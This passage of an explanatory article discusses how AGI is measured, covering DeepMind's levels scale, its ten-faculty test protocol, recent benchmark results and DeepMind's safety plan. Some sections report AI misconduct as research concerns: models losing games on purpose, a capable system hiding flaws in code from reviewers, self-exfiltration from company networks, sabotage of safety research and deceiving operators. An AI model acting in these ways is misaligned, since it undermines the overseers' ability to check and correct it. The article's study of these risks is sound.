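| Executive functions | Pursuing goals | Planning, suppressing a habit, switching between tasks |
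| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular field | Solving mathematical problems, predicting how objects move, forming scientific hypotheses |
| Social cognition | Understanding and responding to people | Cooperation, negotiation, persuasion, deception |

Burnell and colleagues offer this list as a starting point. They hypothesize that the ten faculties cover what a highly capable and general system needs. The list includes moving a body or robot, although the levels paper doesn't require physical skills for AGI.

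Burnell and colleagues do not treat creativity as a separate faculty, because researchers disagree about how to define and measure it. They would instead test some of its ingredients, such as switching between ways of thinking. Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said at an AI summit in India that AGI would have "true creativity", which in science includes asking the right questions, Observer reported. A system could therefore score well on all ten faculties and still lack the creativity he expects of AGI.

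The protocol has five rules for the tasks:

- **Targeted:** each task should isolate a specific ability, so that a low score shows what the system is bad at.
- **Held out:** testers should ideally keep the tasks private. A system that saw the answers in training could score well without having the ability.
- **Independently verified:** an outside party should audit both the tasks and the results.
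- **Varied in difficulty:** some tasks should be easy for people but hard for AI, and others should test the limits of human ability.
- **Varied in format:** a quirk of one kind of question can raise or lower scores, so each faculty needs several kinds, such as multiple-choice questions and tasks with many steps.

A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues don't say how large the sample should be. They propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which covers a wide range of human ability but leaves out people without the schooling that many real-world tasks assume.

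The comparison group therefore differs from the skilled adults in the levels paper, so its 99th percentile is a different standard. The difference is small for attention or recognising emotions, because nearly every adult has these skills. As the programming example shows, it is large for the specialist knowledge that Burnell and colleagues include under memory, such as law, medicine and coding. However, their sample is more practical because the same people can be tested on every task.

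Testers next calculate a score for each person and each system on each faculty. The simplest way is to combine the results of all the tasks for that faculty. Burnell and colleagues suggest that item-response theory might be more reliable. Its statistical models estimate a test-taker's ability while allowing for differences between questions, such as difficulty. The system's position on each faculty is the percentage of people it outscores, and the ten positions form its cognitive profile.

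A system that scores below the human median on one or more of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real-world tasks, while one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample on every faculty. Burnell and colleagues would still want to scrutinize such a system further before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability. They also consider a stricter test, in which the system must match the best score in the sample on every faculty, but say that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

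The protocol's highest profile is harder to reach than Exceptional AGI in one respect, because it requires a system to do well on all ten faculties, while the levels paper requires only most tasks. A system that matched the top 1% of specialists on most tasks but had poor social cognition could be an Exceptional AGI without having the highest profile. A system at the 99th percentile of the representative sample on every faculty would have the highest profile, but it would not be an Exceptional AGI if it fell short of the top 1% of specialists on most tasks.

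Burnell and colleagues want testers to report how uncertain each score is, and they name three main sources of uncertainty. Poor or repetitive tasks may reveal little. A test may lack construct validity, for example because it doesn't isolate the faculty it is meant to measure or because the system has already seen the answers. And AI systems can give very different results when they repeat the same task. For any claim about the 99th percentile, testers should also account for the size of the human sample. If a system is exactly at the 99th percentile, about ten people in a sample of 1,000 should beat it, but chance could easily make that seven or thirteen. Two careful studies could therefore place the same system at the 98.7th and 99.3rd percentiles.

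### What has come of the protocol

Good tests already existed for some abilities, including problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the better tests were public, so AI systems might have been trained on them. DeepMind said it was working with academics on private tests.

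It also held a competition on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science contests, that asked the public for tests of those four faculties and of executive functions. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes: $10,000 for each of the top two entries per faculty and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 and could try their tests on a range of leading models. Lothian (2026), an entrant, writes in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* that the contest was meant to address a problem with existing benchmarks, which mix up recall and reasoning and so make it hard to tell whether a model has solved a new problem or matched it to something in its training data.

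One of the four overall prizes went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition by two researchers at the company Eros Innovation. A model may express uncertainty and then answer as if it were certain, so GAUGE measures both how accurately a model judges its own confidence and whether it declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026) reports that the researchers tested eight leading models on mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, but it describes no comparison with people. Such a test can rank models by how well they handle uncertainty, but it can't give any of them a percentile without human scores.

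Turn Bench won a prize for executive functions. One of its two creators, writing as zxsimon, describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In one set of games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so a good player may have to abandon the original plan. In one game, a small Claude model recognised that starting a farm had been a mistake because it could no longer be finished in time, but kept building it. In the other set, the player fights simplified battles and has to discover which creatures beat which.

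The games clearly show particular failures of planning and flexibility, but they can't show where the 99th percentile of people lies. zxsimon's five human test subjects all found the battle games quite trivial. Five people are far too few, and a larger sample wouldn't help much if nearly everyone won easily. A model that wins such games may be no better than the average person, though losing them does show a real weakness compared with ordinary people.

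Public competitions also conflict with the rule that tasks should be private. In a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker named Kang said Kaggle's hackathons are partly meant to produce open-source results that benefit others. Developers can train on a test once it is public, so testers who want to use a winning design to measure a system's percentile would need to write new, private questions for it.

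The judging has also drawn criticism. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on the trade site nocode.tech, repeats online forum complaints that an AI wrote one of the overall winners. It doesn't name the entry or give evidence beyond the complaints, so it is a weak reason to doubt the results. Even if the judging was sound, a prize doesn't meet the protocol's requirement for an independent audit.

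DeepMind launched another test, Humanity's First Exam, on Kaggle on 24 November 2026. Its 544 prompts check whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). DeepMind is also offering $50,000 in a three-week contest to find more tasks that leading models get wrong. Rojas does not describe the exam as part of the ten-faculty protocol, but it addresses the problem of varying results. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row. This matters to anyone who relies on the model repeatedly, and an average score would hide it.

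### Tools and the harness

A model's harness is the software around it, including its tools, memory and instructions. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work internally, the parts may be hard to separate, and a model tested alone may behave differently from the product people use.

The same model can score differently in different harnesses. Burnell and colleagues compare this to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because someone gave them a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A question about a historical event tests memory if the system has to answer unaided, but it tests search ability if the system can search the internet. Burnell and colleagues let testers decide which tools to allow for each task, but say that the people in the baseline should have the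 same ones.

A claim about a percentile should name the harness as well as the model, because the score can depend on both. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of unfamiliar games in which a player has to work out the goal, and its organisers keep some of the games hidden so that systems can't memorise them. ARC Prize (2026) awarded first place among the open-source entries submitted by the end of June to "The Duck", from a group called Tufa Labs, in which a small language model plays by writing and running code. The model might do much worse if it had to choose each move without running any code.

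A system's score also depends on the instructions it is given. While building Turn Bench, zxsimon worried that models might not be performing at their best, or might even be losing on purpose. He suggests treating any score as the product of what a model can do and how well the tester gets it to do it. A low score could then come from poor instructions, so a tester should try a range of them before concluding that a system lacks an ability. This especially matters for dangerous abilities, because a user might later find instructions that work better.

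### Why a test score may not carry over to real work

Even a well-run test of the ten faculties may not predict how a system will do in a job. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system that can't plan will struggle with long tasks, and that one with poor social understanding will struggle with people, but they say researchers still need to establish such links. They therefore want anyone who deploys a system to test it on the actual work from start to finish. If it fails, tests of separate faculties can help explain why.

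Speed is one reason for a mismatch. A self-driving car has to recognise a hazard in time to avoid it, and a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed across all the tasks. They don't make it a faculty, because it also depends on hardware and network connections.

Google DeepMind also separates what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks and how well its behaviour fits human values. Two systems with the same cognitive profile could differ in these tendencies. A high score for social cognition may mean that a system is good at deceiving people, but it doesn't show how often the system would try to.

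Psychologists have decades of evidence linking people's test scores to success at work, but zxsimon points out that little such evidence exists for language models. He argues that a good benchmark should either closely resemble the work it is meant to predict or give stable results when testers change the wording and context, and he acknowledges that Turn Bench does neither.

Uneven abilities make the problem worse. An employer can assume that a mathematics medallist will get simple sums right, because people who can do the harder task can almost always do the easier one. Hassabis's example shows that this assumption can fail for AI. A high percentile on a benchmark is therefore weaker evidence about untested tasks for an AI system than for a person, so testers need to check more of the work directly.

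## Where current systems fall on the scale

Morris and colleagues placed the leading chatbots at Level 1, Emerging AGI, in September 2023. Their 2025 revision kept that passage and the statement that no public system had reached Competent AGI. The strongest models of late 2026 can do far more than those chatbots, but most published tests compare models with one another or count the tasks they complete. These results don't show what percentage of skilled adults a model outperforms, so placing current models on the scale still involves guesswork.

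### What DeepMind's leaders say

In September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. Its directors are Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google executive. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that in their launch essay they count a system as AGI only if it has every cognitive capability that people have. The directors write that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but they expect those gaps to close soon. Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare that AGI had been achieved.

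None of these statements assigns a model a level, and the DeepMind Institute says its essays should not be read as Google's official view. Legg's remark also fits more than one level. His older definition of AGI is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. That starts at about Level 2, so by this definition the models of September 2026 would still be at Level 1. A system could be a Competent AGI on the scale and still not meet the institute's definition of AGI, because the institute requires every cognitive capability and the scale requires only most cognitive tasks.

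### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games whose goals players have to work out, is one of the few recent tests with human scores. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

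ARC Prize published further results in December 2026:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | No score given |

The ranking of the models can therefore depend on the harness. A model's score also depends on how much reasoning the tester lets it do. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort.

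OpenAI had complained about the harness before Astra came out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it described testing an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with settings that kept its reasoning and condensed its history. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first stage, but Sol completed all six with the new settings. OpenAI benefits from the higher scores, but it has a reasonable case. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system that people use, so the Provider Adapter result is more relevant to placing a product that keeps its reasoning. The Standard result is better for comparing models from different companies on equal terms.

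ARC Prize reports that on 96% of the games' stages, Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested, which puts it above the 50th percentile for efficiency on those stages. This figure is more useful for placing Astra on the scale than its 99.9% score on the test, which doesn't mean that it outperformed 99.9% of people. The people tested are also closer to "skilled adults" than a similar sample would be for law or programming, because nobody has trained for these games and the skill they require is learning.

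The result is therefore good evidence that Astra is at least at Level 2 on one metacognitive task, learning the rules of a small game. It doesn't show whether Astra is at Level 3 or 4, because those levels are set at the 90th and 99th percentiles and the comparison was only with the median person. Learning a game in one session is also easier than learning a job over several months.

### Long tasks and paid work

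METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on estimates of how long they take skilled people. Most of the tasks involve software. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is shorter because the model fails more often on longer tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

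Neither horizon gives a percentile, because a percentile also depends on how often people succeed. Suppose a model completes half of the tasks that take a professional 16 hours. The model is below Level 2 on those tasks if the median professional completes nine out of ten, but above the 50th percentile if the median professional completes three out of ten.

Tests of paid work come closer to the comparison Morris and colleagues want. In OpenAI's GDPval, experienced professionals compare a model's finished work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

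The share of comparisons a model wins doesn't determine its percentile among experts. A model that wins 70% of its comparisons may always beat the same 70% of experts and always lose to the other 30%, which would put it at the 70th percentile, or Level 2. Or it may beat every expert on 70% of the tasks, which would make it better overall than anyone in the sample. To tell these cases apart, testers would need to have several experts do each task and report each expert's results.

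OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). This left open whether Astra met the standard in OpenAI's charter, which is about economically valuable work. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported results from GDPval v2, an internal successor, but they compare the model with its predecessor. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives the improvement as 6.2 percentage points. That shows progress, but it doesn't establish the model's level on DeepMind's scale, since a model at any level could improve by that much.

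OpenAI's other results for the model have the same limitation. The model scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. On a test about real spreadsheets and reports, it answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. The second result is some evidence of reliability, which matters to an employer, but we would need to know how often financial analysts get all five right to turn it into a percentile.

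*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post on One Useful Thing by the business professor Ethan Mollick, describes less formal trials. Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. The model read the code of the keyboard's control apps and wrote six playable games on its first try. He also asked it for a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment sales representatives about planned park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues.

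Mollick concluded that the model is still well behind people in important parts of many tasks, though no longer because of simple errors or made-up facts. His trials show what the model can do with little guidance, but they don't include human scores. Producing a business plan also doesn't show that the business would earn money.

### Mathematics

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists scores that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, from 41.4% on AutomationBench to 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean a higher level, because the levels compare a system's performance with people's. Most professional mathematicians might score far below 97.6% on FrontierMath, and 41.4% on AutomationBench might be better or worse than a typical worker would manage.

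In November 2026, AI systems helped to produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher, announced that he had proved it together with Claude. The proof is strong evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together. It is weaker evidence that the model alone performs at Level 5, even though no mathematician had proved the conjecture before, because VentureBeat says that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and make sense of what AI systems produce.

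Claims about a company's "AI" can also combine the abilities of different models. In September, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. AGI Society says a more capable internal model generated the proof, while GPT-6 Astra helped to formalise and check it. The proof therefore can't count towards Astra's rating as Astra's own discovery.

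Even a model that outperformed every mathematician would only be Superhuman Narrow AI on that evidence.

### An AGI score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a different approach. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their test is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from many years of test results. It covers ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total:

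- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory, which holds information during a task
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories, because they couldn't keep learning from experience as people do. In an April 2026 interview, Hassabis still named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

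GPT-5's score of 57% is a sum of points, not a percentile or a measure of how close it was to AGI in time or effort. Strength in one ability can therefore make up for weakness in another. A system with full marks for nine abilities and zero for storing memories would score 90%, even though it would forget everything it learned on the job. DeepMind's scale doesn't allow this trade-off between tasks, but it does allow a system to fail some tasks completely.

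The comparison group also differs. It consists of well-educated adults rather than specialists, so a system could score 100% and still be below the median specialist in many fields. The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are most useful for showing which abilities lagged, and they don't show how newer models would do.

### Has AGI arrived?

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society found that neither gave a definition or a test, so their claims can't be checked against the scale. Elon Musk went further in a post on 22 November, announcing that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that he didn't name a model or present specific evidence in the post, though he had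 described the Riemann proof as a feat of superintelligence the day before.

Other people have said what they mean by AGI. The consultancy Forrester says that it has arrived, in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Mollick says "almost". Hassabis says it is "soon", according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). ARC Prize cautions that near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't prove that a system is AGI, and Gary Marcus disputes Huang's claim. Their standards are very different:

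| Who | What would count as AGI | Closest level on DeepMind's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester | For "competent" AGI: working effectively in a specific domain under close supervision, on connected tasks lasting days | None in the general column, since one domain is enough |
| Mollick | Being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer | Level 2, for computer tasks only |
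| ARC Prize | Being able to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can | None, since it measures learning rather than performance |
| Marcus | Completing at least eight of ten set tasks, as strong evidence of generality | Several, depending on the task |
| Hassabis | Having all the cognitive abilities that humans have | At least Level 2, but covering every ability |

Forrester's "competent AGI" is especially easy to mistake for Competent AGI on DeepMind's scale, but it is a much lower standard. A system at Forrester's level needs close supervision and can identify gaps in its knowledge but can't reliably fill them.

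Marcus drew up his ten tasks with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. They range from following the plot of an unfamiliar film, which most adults can do, to writing Pulitzer-quality books with little human help, which very few professional writers can do. A system could therefore fail Marcus's test while performing as well as a typical expert in many fields.

AI researcher Yann LeCun answered Musk by pointing out that cars still can't drive themselves everywhere, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. DeepMind's scale leaves out physical tasks, so a system that couldn't control a car could still qualify as ASI. But the scale does include learning new skills, so LeCun's comparison of learning times is relevant. If a system needs far more practice than a person to learn most new cognitive tasks, that would count against it.

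In The News' *New AGI benchmark* (2026), Hassabis also proposes an "Einstein test", which involves training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Current models can't be tested this way because their training data already includes relativity. Someone would have to train a new model, and even a small amount of later material in its training data could reveal the answer.

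The Einstein test sets a much higher standard of performance than Hassabis's definition. Almost no one with the normal range of human cognitive abilities could have discovered general relativity. Most physicists at the 99th percentile couldn't have either, so an Exceptional AGI might fail. Passing would be good evidence of scientific originality but not of generality, because a system could be brilliant at physics and still be poor at negotiation or planning. ARC Prize is also trying to measure originality, and plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

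### Emerging or Competent AGI?

The published evidence fits either Level 1 or Level 2 for the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games, the recent work in mathematics and Mollick's trials all make Level 2 plausible. Level 1 is also plausible because models still have trouble with continual learning and memory, and Mollick found them well behind people in parts of many tasks.

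Whether the best models are Emerging or Competent AGIs could depend on the share of cognitive tasks on which a model must reach the 50th percentile, which Morris and colleagues leave open. If just over half is enough, the best models may well be Competent AGIs. If the requirement is 90%, including learning over long periods, they are more likely to be Emerging AGIs with some exceptional skills.

There is much less evidence for a higher overall rating. To show that a model is an Expert AGI (Level 3), testers would have to compare it with the top tenth of skilled adults in many fields, and none of the tests above does this. The model could still reach Level 3 if the pass mark were lenient. To be an Exceptional AGI (Level 4), it would have to match or beat 99 out of 100 specialists on most tasks, including many outside mathematics and programming. Its remaining weaknesses make that unlikely,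 although it may already perform at Level 4 or 5 on some narrow tasks.

Testers could learn more about where current systems fall on the scale by giving the assignments in a test such as Agents' Last Exam to several hundred professionals and publishing everyone's scores. Each professional would work in their own field with the same tools as the model. More tests that rank models against one another won't settle the question.

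## How DeepMind's safety plan uses exceptional AGI

In DeepMind's April 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues use exceptional AGI (Level 4) as an example of the kind of system they are preparing for. There was no agreed test for placing a system at Level 4 when the plan was published, and the plan doesn't need one. DeepMind's safeguards are triggered when a model comes close to a particular dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help with a major cyberattack, rather than when it reaches the 99th percentile of skilled adults. DeepMind lists those abilities in a separate document.

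### Two uses for Level 4

Shah and colleagues can use Level 4 to imagine a concrete system, which makes some problems easy to see. For example, a programmer who checks code from a system at the 99th percentile will usually be less skilled than the system, and may miss a flaw that it has hidden on purpose. A plan that relied only on such checks would fail at this level.

DeepMind's safety plan also uses Level 4, exceptional AGI, to discuss timing. It calls a timeline short if exceptional AGI arrives before the end of the decade, and describes this as plausible but very uncertain. The plan therefore concentrates on "anytime" safeguards, which DeepMind could quickly add to its current ways of building AI. It leaves out more basic research that might take many years, although it describes that research as worth investing in.

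DeepMind's plan cites forecasts about standards other than Level 4. In October 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave an 80% chance that an AI would pass a version of Turing's test by 2029. In this version, three judges each interview an AI and three people for two hours apiece, and the AI passes if it fools at least two judges. An AI could pass without matching a top lawyer or engineer. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a higher standard than Level 4. These forecasts therefore give only weak support for expecting Level 4 by 2030.

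Shah and colleagues add that the levels paper identifies Level 4 as the threshold where many of the most severe concerns are likely to emerge. In the levels paper itself, Morris and colleagues are less definite and name Levels 4 and 5 together. Their example, taken from thought experiments, is an AI that outperforms its operators on a broad range of tasks and deceives them to achieve a badly specified goal. This is a good reason to worry about very capable systems, but it doesn't show that the danger begins at the 99th percentile rather than the 90th.

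### Why plan before the evidence is in

For most risks, Shah and colleagues favour releasing a technology in stages and fixing problems as they appear, an approach they call "observe and mitigate". They worry that acting too early can backfire. Their example is airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

This strategy doesn't work for severe harm, because the first incident could be a disaster. But precautions against a danger that nobody has seen are based on little evidence, so they may be useless, excessive or impossible to carry out. Shah and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma.

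DeepMind's safety plan divides the risks into two groups. DeepMind works now on risks from abilities it can foresee from current progress, and defers the rest until it knows more. Waiting has advantages, since a safeguard is easier to design once researchers know how an ability arises, and some worries may prove unfounded. But deferring a risk is safe only if the developer can foresee it early enough to prepare.

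### What the plan covers and what it defers

The plan covers AI built by today's methods, in which developers train large neural networks by making many small adjustments. Such AI includes chatbots, models that reason at length before answering, and agents that use tools. Tools can turn a weak threat into a serious one. For example, a misaligned system could more easily copy itself out of a company's computers if it could scan the network.

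Shah and colleagues also cover systems with ideas or abilities that people can't easily understand without help. They propose "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge AI. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers, including mistakes a human judge would have missed. The researchers think this could work on systems moderately more capable than their overseers, though perhaps not on a superintelligence.

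The plan only partly covers recursive improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. It covers AI that does the same kind of research as human researchers, including the danger that a misaligned system sabotages that research. It defers the risks from a system that edits its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

The plan also defers work on goal drift. A system might learn something in use that changes how it understands the world, and its goals could change as a result, so that its earlier safety training might no longer work. Shah and colleagues thought this unlikely in the near future because models were poor at learning new things on the fly, citing the ARC-AGI benchmark, which was easy for people and hard for AI. That evidence is now weaker, since GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than the median person on nearly all of a later version, ARC-AGI-3.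 Working out the rules of a small game is still very different from rethinking one's goals, but Shah and colleagues said researchers should monitor this kind of learning to notice when goal drift became more plausible.

The last subject DeepMind defers is the novel risks of superintelligence, meaning general intelligence far beyond the human level. DeepMind can't design safeguards for abilities it can't yet describe, and it expects AI to be doing much of the safety research by the time superintelligence arrives. Each generation of well-behaved systems would help make the next one safe, a process DeepMind calls bootstrapping.

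Bootstrapping depends heavily on the first of DeepMind's two lines of defence against misalignment, which is training a model to pursue the intended goals. The second is limiting the damage if that training fails. This might stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but it wouldn't make the model try its best at safety research. The model could also sabotage that research in ways that people would struggle to detect. DeepMind therefore needs the training to succeed at around Level 4 if it is to rely on AI to solve later problems.

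### The assumptions behind the plan

Shah and colleagues make five assumptions about how AI will develop. One is that the leading systems will keep coming from the current approach of using more computing power, more data and better algorithms. Much of the plan would be unnecessary if progress stalled, and they say they would have to rethink it fundamentally if a different approach took over.

Shah and colleagues also assume there is no human ceiling, meaning that AI won't stop improving once it matches the best people. In 2024 the strongest chess program had a rating of 3643, while the highest rating any person has reached is 2882. At those ratings, the program's expected score against that person is 98.8%. Shah and colleagues know of no principled reason why other abilities should stop at the human level. This assumption makes it harder to justify planning only for Level 4, because more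 capable systems could follow.

The uncertain timeline affects which safeguards they choose, as described above. It doesn't give them a reason to stop at any particular level.

The fourth assumption is that progress could accelerate once AI does AI research. Shah and colleagues use an economic growth model to show when this would happen:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, I is the amount of research effort, and θ is a constant. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A. A larger λ means that extra effort helps more, and a larger β means that improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c, the effort is c × A, because better software does more research on the same machines. Replacing I with c × A gives:

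dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, λ is 1 and β is 0.5. The second takes about 8.5 months and the third takes 6, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after about 41 months. No real system could reach infinite efficiency, but growth could be very fast before something stopped it. If β is 1.25 instead, the second doubling takes about 14 months and the third about 17, so progress slows.

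The evidence doesn't settle which case is right. Shah and colleagues cite estimates of λ divided by β from several fields of software, where a value above 1 means acceleration. The best data, from computer chess, give 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. In four other fields the middle estimates are above 1, but the data are too weak to rule out a value below 1. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which biases its growth estimates upward, and purchases of more computers, which biases them downward.

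If AI progress accelerated, limiting the plan to Level 4 would be riskier, because DeepMind might have only months to prepare for more capable systems. Shah and colleagues hope that AI will also speed up safety research.

### Why continuity matters most

DeepMind's plan can stop at Level 4 because of its fifth assumption, approximate continuity. This is the assumption that general capabilities won't make large jumps unless inputs such as computing power and research effort also increase a lot. Developers would then encounter somewhat less capable systems first and could use them to test safeguards and spot new risks.

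The assumption concerns how much AI improves for a given amount of input, such as research work, rather than in a given period of time. If automated researchers did ten years' work in one year, AI could improve enormously in that year without violating the assumption. Shah and colleagues also allow for some surprises, provided they are rare, affect only a narrow ability, and don't take a model in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably.

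The safety plan's evidence includes the history of technology, in which large jumps are rare, especially where many people are already working on a problem. Average scores across many AI tests are also fairly predictable. One study forecast the results of using ten times as much computing power to within 20 percentage points. A tenfold increase takes about 20 months if the computing power used for training keeps growing fourfold a year. The margin is still wide, since a forecast of 60% could turn out to be anything from 40% to 80%.

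Some apparent jumps in ability come from how testers score answers. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If its success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its score on the whole problem rises from 11% to 60%. The underlying skill improved gradually, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't remove the concern. A hacker needs the whole attack to work, so the sudden rise in the whole-problem score may be what matters.

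They also point out that users may discover a way to get more out of a model after its release. Many people would then gain access to abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for AI developers, argues that recent models follow long-term trends. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic later reported 93% for Mythos. This is only modest support for continuity, because the test covers one kind of work and, with a maximum score of 100%, can't show a large jump from 80%.

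If AI progress is not continuous, a developer could go from a Level 2 system to a Level 5 system without ever having a Level 4 system to study. The risks that Shah and colleagues deferred would arrive before anyone had worked on them, and testing safeguards on weaker systems would reveal little about the new one. Shah and colleagues accept that if AI went in one step from chatbots to making all human economic activity obsolete, they would very likely have missed some major problem. Developers could prepare for smaller surprises by leaving wider safety margins, but if progress were completely unpredictable, the margins needed would be impractical for any company.

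### DeepMind's 2026 paper on superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) takes up the subject that the safety plan deferred. Legg and Dafoe worked on both papers. The new paper covers four ways AI could go from AGI to superintelligence: more computing power, a new approach to AI, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and recursive improvement. It also covers what might slow each of them down.

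Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at the human median on most cognitive tasks, which is Level 2. The safety plan uses it for exceptional AGI, which is Level 4. Genewein and colleagues set superintelligence higher than Level 5. Such a system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

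The 2026 paper's stated goal is to map possible routes and obstacles rather than propose safeguards. The paper shows that DeepMind now studies superintelligence in some detail, but it isn't evidence that the company has extended its safety plan to cover superintelligence.

The paper raises a problem for a plan that stops at Level 4. Developers can copy an AI system, run many copies at once and let them share what they learn. A percentile compares one system with individual people, so it doesn't measure what a million copies could do together. Genewein and colleagues count such a group as a single superintelligence if it is capable enough. Shah and colleagues note that automating human abilities at much greater scale and speed could produce results beyond anything people achieve. Some of the deferred risks could therefore appear while each copy still tests at Level 4.

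They could also appear soon. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, from cheaper hardware (1.5 times), more spending (2.5 times) and more efficient software (3 times). Shah and colleagues plan for the abilities that might arise over "the next several scales". If each scale means a tenfold increase in effective computing power, reaching them could take only a few years.

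### Four kinds of risk

Shah and colleagues sort risks by what would prevent them, not by the harm they would cause. Besides misuse and misalignment, they name two other areas:

- **Mistakes:** the AI causes harm without knowing it. For example, a system that runs a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and changing any one of them wouldn't have prevented it.

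This way of sorting can split a familiar danger, people losing control of AI, into several parts. The loss of control counts as misuse if someone deliberately sets the AI loose, misalignment if the AI escapes on its own, and a structural risk if society gradually hands over its decisions to AI.

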